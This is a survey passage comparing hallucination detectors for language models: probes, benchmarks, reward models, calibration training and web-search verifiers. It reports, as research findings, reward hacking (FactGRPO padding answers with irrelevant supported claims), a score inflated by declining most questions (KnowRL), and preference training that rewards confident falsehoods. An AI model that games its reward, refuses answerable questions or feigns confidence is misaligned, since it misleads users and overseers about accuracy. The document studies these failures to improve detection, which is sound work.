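A developer who cannot see a model's hidden states can train a classifier on text alone. The usual method is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights of a pretrained language model on labelled examples so that it outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word. The input can be a question with its answer or, to test faithfulness, a source document with a summary. The classifier can check text from any model, including commercial ones. But without a source document, it can rely only on what it learned in training and the style of the writing.

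One score for a whole answer is also of little use if the answer is a biography with forty facts, three of them wrong. A word-level detector instead uses the probe's formula to score each token, but labels that detailed are hard to get. In 2024, CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes to mark the parts of a text that conflict with its source document. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did the same for facts about the world, where there is no single document to compare with.

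### Labels from web search

Obeso and colleagues labelled only entities, such as names, dates and citations. These occupy definite tokens, whereas a claim can be spread over a sentence and is often complete only at the end. The researchers had five open models write long answers to prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible, including biographies, legal cases and requests for references. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence and marked each as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations.

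These labels contain many mistakes. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, and the procedure found 729 of them (81%) but wrongly flagged 16% of the entities they had left unchanged.

An entity usually has several tokens, and often only one is wrong. In "born in 2002", the mistake may be in the final digits. The researchers therefore gave each entity the score of its most suspect (highest-scoring) token. Training began by fitting every token and gradually shifted to fitting that token in each entity.

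They built two versions. The linear probe uses the formula above and leaves the language model unchanged. The LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's layers, which makes detection more accurate but can change what the model writes. A penalty on such changes nearly eliminated them in Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUROC stayed at 0.89. The table gives AUROCs for long answers (the LongFact prompts) and short ones (TriviaQA).

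| Detector | Long, 8B | Long, 70B | Short, 8B | Short, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The most often quoted result from this work is the LoRA probe's score of 0.90 on Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. The linear probe reached 0.87, so most of the gain came without altering the model. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. On short answers from the 8B model, however, the linear probe did worse than token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and needs no labels.

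The test may favour the probes somewhat, because both the training and test labels came from Claude's web searches. If a search finds nothing about a real but obscure chemist, the procedure marks the name as a hallucination. A probe can learn to flag obscure names, and the test would count those flags as correct. Random labelling mistakes, by contrast, lower every detector's score. The bias shared by the training and test labels could explain some of the 0.19 gap, but probably not all of it.

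Short answers are much easier to label than long text, so Obeso and colleagues tested whether a linear probe trained only on TriviaQA could check long text. At every training size, it scored about 0.10 lower than a probe trained on long text. When both were tested on short answers, the probe trained on long text scored less than 0.05 below the one trained on short answers. The probe design and training procedure were the same in both cases, and the researchers attribute the difference to the data. They had labelled only the words that answered the question in the trivia data, so those labels gave the probe no training in judging a date mentioned in passing or finding one invented name among twenty real ones.

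The probes also worked on text that other models had written. In tests of every pairing of the five models, a LoRA probe's AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's answers than on its own model's. The probe's model only reads the other model's answers, so the signal can't depend entirely on what happens inside a model as it writes. Probes on larger models were better detectors, and text from larger models was harder to check. A probe on a Mistral model did about as well when trained on Llama's labelled answers as on Mistral's own, so developers can share the cost of labelling.

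Obeso and colleagues also made models stop and say "I don't know" as soon as the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Using the probe raised the share of attempted questions it got right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant that about half of the correct answers were lost. The researchers consider this impractical for real use.

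### Sorting OpenHalDet by its use of labels

*OpenHalDet*, from June 2026, is a wider test, with more tasks and more detectors. Each trained detector learns from 60% of the dataset it is tested on. Li and colleagues' average scores for each level of model access hardly differ on the small Llama models, but the white-box group mixes detectors trained on correctness labels with detectors that weren't, so its average is a poor measure of how much labels help.

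It can be hard to tell which detectors were trained on labelled answers. Li and colleagues' overview lists MIND as unsupervised and SEP as supervised by semantic entropy, which matches the original designs. But according to their implementation notes, they fitted both to correctness labels, because MIND's original training method did not suit so many kinds of task. MIND's score of 0.78 on question answering with Llama-3.2-3B therefore doesn't show that a probe can do this well without labels.

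The five trained detectors are SAPLMA, MIND, SEP, PRISM and ICR Probe. Ten others use no labels, counting two versions of SelfCheckGPT separately. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, the trained group averages 0.76 and the label-free group 0.68. HaloScope and CCS fit neither group. HaloScope uses labels to choose its settings, and CCS uses them only to decide which end of its scale means "hallucination". Both scored low (0.61 and 0.56), and including them would lower the trained average to 0.71.

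Averages matter less to a developer who can pick one good detector. On the same task, SAPLMA scored 0.81, compared with 0.76 for perplexity and 0.74 for the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT. The next table compares the best detector of each kind on two of the four main models.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: label-free | Llama-3.1-8B: trained | Qwen3-14B: label-free | Qwen3-14B: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
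| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Answering from retrieved text | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Summarisation | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Science problems | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Tool use | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The best trained detector beat the best label-free one in 24 of 32 comparisons across all four models and eight tasks, even though there were half as many trained detectors to choose from. It always won on question answering, retrieved text, science and tool use. Its lead was usually below 0.10, which is useful but much smaller than the gain Obeso and colleagues found on long text.

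A detector trained on labels can still do worse than label-free ones. ICR Probe, which tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, scored 0.61 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, below all ten label-free detectors. Li and colleagues tested detectors on Llama-3.3-70B with seven datasets. The best trained detector came first on all seven, but the trained detector SAPLMA scored below the best label-free detector on four.

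Most of the gain on question answering comes from certain kinds of question, such as those about popular myths. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA's AUROC was within 0.02 of the best label-free detector's on all four main models, sometimes above it and sometimes below. On TruthfulQA, which is built around popular myths, SAPLMA led by 0.06 to 0.19. Models tend to repeat myths confidently, so disagreement between sampled answers and low probability are poor signs of error there, and a probe can improve more on label-free methods. Tan and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their probe kept most of its accuracy on errors that a model repeats. The TruthfulQA evidence is limited, though, because the test set has only about 150 answers.

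### Tasks where labels did not help

Label-free detectors scored higher in the other eight comparisons: three on code, two each on mathematics and multilingual reading, and one on summarisation. The clearest case in the table is mathematics with Qwen3-14B, where the best label-free detector, LN-Entropy, scored 0.825 and SAPLMA scored 0.772. LN-Entropy measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own sampled answers.

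That average combines two sets of word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. On SVAMP, nearly every detector's AUROC for this model is a whole multiple of 1/675, which is what a test set with 5 wrong answers and 135 right ones would produce. Moving one wrong answer from the top of the ranking to the bottom would then change the AUROC by 0.2. The training set is three times as large and has the same proportion of errors, so the probes would have had only about 15 wrong answers to learn from. Strong models make few errors on easy tasks, so trained detectors have few examples of errors to learn from, while label-free detectors don't need any.

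Some of the results on code are just as uncertain. HumanEval, one of the two programming sets, has only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B. SAPLMA scored 0.78 on them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94. Asking the model whether its own code was correct scored 0.87, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.97. There is stronger evidence that a consistency method can beat trained detectors on summarisation. On 200 summaries by the same model, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.70, and the best trained detector scored 0.62.

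Li and colleagues' timing test is another hint that probes do worse with few training examples. It used at most 100 answers from each of four datasets, so about 60 for training. The AUROCs listed with the timings apparently come from these small runs, and they average 0.58 for SAPLMA and 0.77 for perplexity. In the full test on the same four datasets, SAPLMA averaged 0.72 and perplexity 0.67. Too few training examples would explain SAPLMA's lower score in the small runs. But perplexity needs no training and its score also changed by 0.10, so chance probably had a large effect too.

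### Two comparisons that disagree

Trained detectors did less well when Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in September 2026. Methods without training labels led on five of seven question sets and tied on a sixth. Some leads were tiny, such as 0.721 against 0.714 on finance and law questions and 0.812 against 0.809 on handwritten cheques. Others were larger, as on financial summaries, where the best label-free method scored 0.75 and the best trained one 0.63.

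These trained detectors were classifiers that learned from token probabilities and from the similarity of ten sampled answers, so they could only reweigh information that label-free methods also use. They were not probes, because OpenAI does not give customers access to hidden states. Labelled answers were also scarce, with at most 200 for each question set. Comparing eight label-free methods with only five trained ones also made it more likely that a label-free method would come first by luck.

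The classifiers also lacked the runner-up tokens, which OpenAI's interface did not return for GPT-5.4. Runners-up can show that the model nearly wrote a different date or amount. When Pawar and colleagues tested the older GPT-4.1-mini on the finance and law questions, having three candidates per token instead of one raised the average AUROC of their main trained classifier from 0.63 to 0.74. It made no difference on SQuAD, a reading test.

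Trained classifiers did better on the other three models, leading on four of seven question sets with GPT-4.1-mini, four of five with Llama 3.3 70B and three of seven with GPT-5.1. The main classifier was within 0.05 of the best method in 20 of the 26 combinations of model and question set.

The detector had one of its largest successes on SQuAD with GPT-4.1-mini, where it scored 0.76 and no label-free method exceeded 0.58. SQuAD answers are short phrases copied from a passage, and the most informative feature was response length. Pawar and colleagues suspect that this reflects the format of the task and not a general sign of hallucination. The result shows how a trained detector can gain on a familiar task without detecting falsehood. A developer who only needs to check short copied answers like these can still use the detector.

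Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison of 22 methods favours trained probes much more strongly. They introduced DRIFT, a probe based on how hidden states change between layers. It takes the average hidden state at four depths, from 60% to 85% of the way through the model, and calculates the differences between all six pairs. For Llama-3.3-70B this produces 49,164 numbers, which go into a logistic classifier. On HaluBench, DRIFT reached an AUROC of 0.915. SAPLMA reached 0.911, as did a version of DRIFT that joined the hidden states without taking differences. Across 12 models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88, so DRIFT's added complexity brought no measurable improvement.

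Label-free methods did much worse on the same data. On Llama-3.3-70B, P(True) scored 0.60, SelfCheckGPT 0.54, and INSIDE, the method that introduced EigenScore, 0.50. These scores are much lower than those in *OpenHalDet*, perhaps because the models were mostly reading text they had not written. Hussain and Kantarcioglu apparently ran the same 500 labelled responses from HaluBench, a published dataset, through all 12 models. If a model doesn't know the subject, comparing its own samples with an answer from another source is a poor test of that answer, and SelfCheckGPT's inventors designed it for a model's own text. Probes are less affected, as Obeso and colleagues found when they used probes on other models' answers.

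HaluBench may also contain an easy clue to which responses are hallucinated. A measure of word overlap between the response and the reference answer, which uses no hidden states, reached 0.77. The best single probe, a classifier with thousands of weights, was already near its full accuracy with only 20 labelled responses. An AUROC of 0.91 on this set is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Four of the other five datasets included the correct answer in the prompt, so their scores are even less informative.

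The remaining dataset was RAGTruth, in which models answer or summarise from retrieved documents. On it, DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46, no better than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although their results table also lists one at 0.39 and one at 0.78. But Li and colleagues found that SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on the same dataset with their four main models. They had each model write its own responses and used a language model to label them, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 responses that human experts had labelled. Either difference could have affected the scores, but neither study tested them separately.

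Trained detectors did best when they had access to hidden states and many errors to learn from, which explains much of the disagreement over labels. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on TruthfulQA, DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best scores with about 250 labelled answers. Half the answers in that set are wrong by design, so 250 labels include about 125 errors. A developer whose model is wrong 4% of the time would have to label more than 3,000 answers to find as many.

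Only OpenAI could run the most informative test on GPT-5.4, a probe on the model's hidden states. Pawar and colleagues found that labels add little to the few signals that customers receive, but their results don't show how well such a probe would do.

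## What does human feedback add to detection?

Labelled errors are scarce, but developers have large collections of judgements about which answers are better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses two such collections, one of 273,000 ranked pairs of answers and one of 569,000 answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness. If these judgements can be used to identify false answers, they could replace much of the labelling that probes need.

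### Labels, preferences and locations

"Human feedback" can mean three kinds of information. Suppose someone asks a model who composed the opera *Fidelio*, and the model answers, "Mozart wrote *Fidelio*, which opened in Vienna in 1791." An expert who marks this answer as wrong gives a correctness label, the kind of information probes learn from. Someone who picks the better of this answer and another gives a preference. Someone who underlines "Mozart" and "1791" shows where the errors are.

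Researchers do not always distinguish correctness labels from preferences. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about correctness labels but present it as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually relies on preferences.

### How preferences become a score

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number, r, for an answer to a given question. Developers usually train it on pairs in which a person has chosen one answer over the other. Sometimes a language model or an answer key makes the choice instead. The standard method assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use:

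P(A is chosen over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the same function that turns a probe's sum into a probability. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. In RLHF, the developer then trains a language model to write answers that get high scores.

Suppose 100 people compare the Mozart answer with a correct but hesitant one: "I think it was Beethoven, but I'm not certain." Few raters know much about opera, none looks up the answer, and 70 choose the Mozart answer because it is fluent and specific. The reward model fits these choices best when the Mozart answer scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the Beethoven answer. A developer who treated a low reward as a sign of hallucination would flag the correct answer before the false one. If the raters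 had an answer key and 90 chose Beethoven, the correct answer would score about 2.20 higher.

Several papers describe this bias towards fluent answers as common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes it to annotators who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models the choice between a fluent falsehood and a plainer truth mathematically, but it assumes the bias rather than measuring it.

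The formula has another problem, which better raters would not solve. It uses only the difference between two scores for the same question, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question leaves the training loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not force a score of 2 on an opera question to mean the same as a score of 2 on a tax question. Scores may still be roughly comparable across questions because one network computes them all, but training does not ensure this, and a detector that applies the same threshold to every question depends on it.

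### Can reward models pick the correct answer?

Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models. The factuality part of their benchmark has 475 questions from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. A reward model succeeds if it ranks the accurate answer first, so guessing scores 25%. Among the leading models, LMUnit, a language model trained to judge answers, scored highest at 87.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, which has only 8 billion parameters, reached 84.6%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.5% when prompted to judge the answers.

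Reward models can therefore carry a good deal of information about truth, though these figures may overstate how much. Two language models labelled the answers, and Malik and colleagues kept only the answers that both labelled the same way, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Some of the wrong answers came from models instructed to make subtle mistakes, which may differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

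Scores are lower on JudgeBench, where a model must pick the correct one of two answers and guessing would score 50%. Of the 21 models listed in *Diffusion Reward Models*, 19 scored between 53% and 65%, and the best, another Skywork model, scored 73%. That score is not equivalent to an AUROC of 0.73, because JudgeBench compares two answers to the same question, while AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions.

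A detector usually has to score a single answer without others to compare it with. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots acting as judges do much worse when they score answers this way. GPT-4.1 identified the best long answer 74.6% of the time when it saw the candidates together, but 53.1% when it scored them separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. The judges often gave several answers the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie for first place as a failure. Most of these comparisons concerned overall quality, not only factual accuracy.

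Huang and colleagues also tested factual errors in isolation. They had Gemini 2.5 write answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then made two copies of each. For every 1,000 tokens, they inserted a false statement into one copy and a similar but true statement at the same place in the other. GPT-4o was better at identifying the false copy when answers were short and when the errors were near the beginning or end. An older Skywork reward model handled length better but did best on errors near the end. The test covered only these two models, and GPT-4o also wrote the false statements, so the pattern may differ for other models and errors.

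These benchmarks and *OpenHalDet* do not compare reward models with perplexity or semantic entropy, so it is unclear whether a reward model trained on preferences would detect hallucinations better than a label-free method on the same answers. Developers can avoid this question by training the reward model on correctness labels as well as preferences. *HARPO* (2026) does this with labelled hallucinations from RAGTruth, but the resulting model is effectively a trained detector.

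### How reliable are the raters?

People often disagree about whether an answer is correct. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, several people rate the same answer from 0 to 4. According to *Diffusion Reward Models*, the highest and lowest correctness ratings differed by at least 2 points for 42% of answers, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings. The figures for helpfulness were almost the same (43% and 24%), although helpfulness seems much more subjective. In MultiPref, a dataset in which people compare two answers, raters preferred opposite answers in 46% of pairs.

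Averaging over more raters reduces random disagreement but does not remove a bias that the raters share. In the *Fidelio* example, a single rater picks the wrong answer 70% of the time. With 11 such raters voting independently, the majority picks the wrong answer 92% of the time, even though a majority vote looks more reliable than one person's opinion.

Feedback from ordinary users may be even weaker, because many of them do not check what they read. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had access to fact-checking tools. Some always checked the answers and others never did. A warmer tone made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, although this may be partly because those who chose to consult them differed from those who did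 not.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found a similar effect in a study that McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was badly wrong. A reward model trained on approval from such users could learn to give higher scores to a friendly tone, which would make it a worse detector. A language model trained on those scores would then become harder for people to check.

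### What feedback does to a model's own confidence

Feedback also changes the model a detector has to check. If raters prefer a single confident answer, RLHF makes the model more likely to give that answer every time, which leaves methods based on repeated answers less variation to measure. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) argues that this is why methods that need only one answer can succeed on preference-trained models where sampling fails. It cites an earlier study in which answer diversity fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also cites a proof that the standard form of RLHF can cause this loss of diversity even with a perfect reward model.

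Less variety in a model's answers does not always harm detection. Semantic entropy ignores wording, so it is unaffected if a model merely stops rephrasing the same answer, but it loses information if the model starts repeating one wrong answer instead of giving different ones.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces reports of overconfidence after reinforcement learning back to at least 2019. Preferences are one cause. Another is the reward developers largely use to train reasoning models, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Like most benchmarks, this reward encourages guessing, as *Why language models hallucinate* points out. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

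Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that honest confidence pays. In their method, RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. In general, the best policy is to state the true probability p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

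They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, removing some of the passages needed to answer them so that the model would often be unsure. The table compares RLCR with the same base model trained on correctness alone, using several ways to get a confidence score from the correctness-trained model. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The "other" columns average results over six datasets not used in training.

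| Source of the confidence score | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary training, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
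| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR turned stated confidence from a useless signal into a fairly good one, with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1% on HotpotQA, against 63.0% for ordinary training). Damani and colleagues write that answer probability performs poorly, which is true of its calibration, but on HotpotQA it ranked wrong answers below right ones better than any other method, including RLCR. It also needs no labels beyond those already used to train the model. On the other datasets, RLCR was clearly best.

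In RLCR, the model learned to state its confidence from 20,000 answers checked against a key, so the method depends on labels even though reading a stated confidence seems not to. RLCR therefore shows that correctness labels can improve a confidence signal, but not that preferences can. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

Preference training can also be used to increase variety. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies DPO to whole sets of answers. The preferred set expresses one answer in several wordings, and the rejected set is repetitive. This could help semantic entropy only if the model's wrong answers also become more varied in meaning, which the preferred sets do not directly train.

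Other developers have tried to reward factual accuracy directly. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five such methods, most of which replace human preferences with automated checks. They trained the same Llama model with each method, and none of the resulting models clearly beat the original overall. One method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under these rewards alone, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The released KnowRL model declined most questions on SimpleQA, and its score rose partly because refusals don't count towards it.

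Another method, FactGRPO, rewards claims supported by evidence, even if they are irrelevant. In the reproduction, 36% of its biographies contained irrelevant claims. This test used only a tenth of the original training, so the full method might help. Even so, these results suggest that a score can distinguish true claims from false ones but still be a poor training target, because a model can raise it without becoming more accurate.

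### Showing where the error is

A preference between two long answers doesn't show which sentence is wrong. The best-known early finding on more specific feedback is the title of a 2023 paper by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. The title describes an improvement in correcting errors that someone else has already found, whereas a detector's task is to find them. Karbasi and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as evidence that a little human feedback greatly improves models' ability to detect hallucinations.

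Researchers have since tried to automate this with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) gives a reason to score each step, since most of the 200 hallucinations it sampled came from incorrect reasoning steps, which a reward for the final answer does not separately penalise.

Process reward models still miss many of these errors. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that they often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. This is partly because correct steps outnumber incorrect ones even in failed solutions. For example, a ten-step solution that is wrong from step eight onward has seven correct steps and three incorrect ones. A model that approved every step would judge 70% of them correctly without finding any errors.

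In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), a standard process reward model had an F1 score of about 60 out of 100 on problems that combine text and images. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

Feedback on individual sentences has had mixed results as a training signal. FactAlign, which Amatya and colleagues also reproduced, trains a model on judgements of each sentence and of the whole answer. The released model scored 2.7 points higher than its base model on a measure of factual precision and coverage. The version they retrained scored 2.6 points lower than its baseline, but they had left out the general-purpose part of the training data. The original FactAlign paper also reported no gain without that data, so sentence-level feedback alone does not explain the released model's improvement.

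## When does checking against outside evidence beat asking the model itself?

An external verifier, like the one used for FactGRPO's reward, can catch an error that a model repeats confidently every time, because the verifier doesn't rely on the model's confidence. But its accuracy is limited by the evidence it finds.

A language model that judges answers counts as an external verifier only if it has something to compare them with, such as a document or search results. A judge given only the answer relies on its own training, so it can make the same factual errors as the model that wrote the answer.

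### Splitting an answer into claims

Long answers usually mix true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and measures the share that a chosen source supports. If Wikipedia supports 24 of the 30 facts in a biography, the biography scores 80%.

In one of their examples, a sentence says that an actor made his debut in the 1992 film *The Moon is the Sun's Dream* and played small and supporting roles throughout the 1990s. They split it into six facts. One is only that "he" made his debut in "the film", which nobody can check without knowing who he is and which film is meant. Later verifiers add a step that rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own.

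The next step is to retrieve evidence. The automatic version of FActScore takes the Wikipedia page of the person the claim is about and picks the five most relevant passages. A language model reads the passages and judges whether the claim is true.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a search query for the claim, looks at the results and writes another query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim. The model gets only short snippets from the search results, so SAFE can reject a true claim whose support is in a table or footnote further down the page.

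Fan and colleagues built a verifier that opens full pages and PDFs and stops searching once it has enough evidence. Opening the full text matters when a model cites a real source but misreports it. In one of their examples, a model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists, but it describes a test whose answers must not change over time.

One study compared verifiers with two human annotators on about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The humans judged whether the source supported each claim, and the study's own verifier agreed with them 87.9% of the time, OpenAI's web search 84.9% and SAFE 81.8%. The two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The verifier's lead over OpenAI's search is about four claims, so it could be due to chance.

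A model that can search while it writes still needs a verifier. On the difficult questions in *HalluHard*, about 60% of the claims by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were hallucinations without web search, and about 30% were with it.

The best model for one fact-checking step may not be the best for another. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than GPT-4.5 at extracting and judging claims but worse at retrieving evidence.

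### How small error rates add up

Suppose an answer has 30 claims, 3 of them false, and a verifier catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average it flags 2.7 false claims and 1.35 true ones, so two thirds of its flags are right. Such a verifier would be very useful to an editor who checks every flagged claim.

The same verifier is much less useful for approving answers automatically. If it wrongly flags 5% of true claims and its errors are independent, it will approve an answer with 30 true claims only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). To approve such answers 90% of the time, it could wrongly flag only about 0.35% of true claims.

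A developer could instead accept any answer with at most two flags. This rule would accept 81% of 30-claim answers with no false claims and reject 92% of those with three. However, it would also accept 60% of those with one false claim, and that claim could be important.

In practice, a verifier's errors are not independent, because claims about the same event often depend on the same search result, and one bad page can make the verifier wrong about several claims at once. At the same average error rate, this clustering tends to let more wholly true answers pass without a flag, but it also makes several false claims more likely to pass together.

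False alarms also limit tools that check citations. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), checking citations with a language model is worthwhile only in narrow circumstances, such as when many of the citations are fabricated or a person reviews the flagged ones.

### Judges without evidence

In 2024, even the best language models missed most errors on some tasks. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) had experts label 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2, then prompted 12 models to find the answers with errors. One task was to decide whether factual questions were answerable or were based on a mistake. A newer version of GPT-4 caught only 13% of GPT-4's wrong answers on this task, while human experts caught 86%. Of the answers the newer version flagged, 88% did contain errors.

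Supplying evidence did not solve the problem. In another task, GPT-4 had checked claims against a text. The newer GPT-4, given the same text, caught only 12% of the faulty checks.

Later models also did poorly in some tests. In *ReFACT* (2025), GPT-4o was right only 60% of the time when comparing true scientific answers with false ones, where guessing would score 50%. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added more and more errors to answers and found that language-model judges generally tracked the decline in accuracy less well than other techniques.

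*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on claims from long answers. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 31% of unsupported claims on one dataset and 58% on another, while GPT-4.1 caught 26% and 39%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 results, but the judges still tended to approve too many claims. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may do better.

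Language models judge claims much more accurately when they have the right document. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gave models the full text of a court opinion and a claim about it. All but one of the models judged more than 90% of claims correctly. They were better at noticing when the opinion contradicted a claim than when it didn't support the claim. This weakness matters to lawyers because an invented detail can look plausible when nothing in the opinion contradicts it.

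### Verifiers and other detectors on the same answers

Few studies run external verifiers and label-free detectors on the same answers. One of the clearest comparisons is in the appendix to *FActScore*. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model judged facts from biographies by InstructGPT and ChatGPT in three ways: with no other information, against new biographies by the model that wrote the original (a form of SelfCheckGPT), and against Wikipedia passages. The table gives F1 scores for finding unsupported facts.

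| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every fact | 71.4 | 58.3 |
| Judge alone | 61.2 | 52.2 |
| New biographies | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Wikipedia passages | 78.7 | 61.9 |

Only the version with Wikipedia passages did better than flagging everything. ChatGPT, a stronger judge, gained even more from the passages, which raised its F1 from 40.0 to 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies and from 25.4 to 80.2 on its own biographies.

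The test favoured retrieval because every person had a Wikipedia page and the human annotators also used Wikipedia to label the facts. Manakul and colleagues had earlier found that SelfCheckGPT did almost as well without retrieval as with it. Min and colleagues suggest this is because the earlier test used better-known people. If so, outside evidence helps most with subjects that reference works cover but the model doesn't know well.

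The 2026 results from Zheng and colleagues are less favourable to retrieval. They compared judges without search with five existing verifiers: FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore (which skips claims that can't be checked), FIRE (which keeps searching until it can decide) and VeriFastScore (a model trained to extract and check claims together). All but VeriFastScore ran on GPT-4.1. Their own verifier, EAVer, is a small model trained to group related claims and search only when it is unsure.

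In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. "Missed" is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier accepted. The two datasets are VeriFastScore's own test set (VFS) and FaStFact-Bench (FFB), which human annotators labelled.

| Verifier | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, VFS | Missed, VFS | Macro-F1, FFB | Missed, FFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
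| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 61.3 | 74% | 70.7 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 65.1 | 69% | 72.2 | 42% |
| FActScore | 36 | 64.8 | 57% | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 63.4 | 64% | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 63.4 | 55% | 60.9 | 50% |
| FIRE | 38 | 63.4 | 64% | 69.3 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 70.6 | 38% | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 73.4 | 42% | 74.1 | 36% |

The four verifiers that ran on GPT-4.1 had slightly higher macro-F1 than GPT-4.1 alone on the first dataset, but lower on the second. They missed fewer unsupported claims in seven of the eight comparisons, so the lower scores probably mean they also rejected more supported ones. On the second dataset, Opus 4.8 without search did better than GPT-4.1 with 107 searches.

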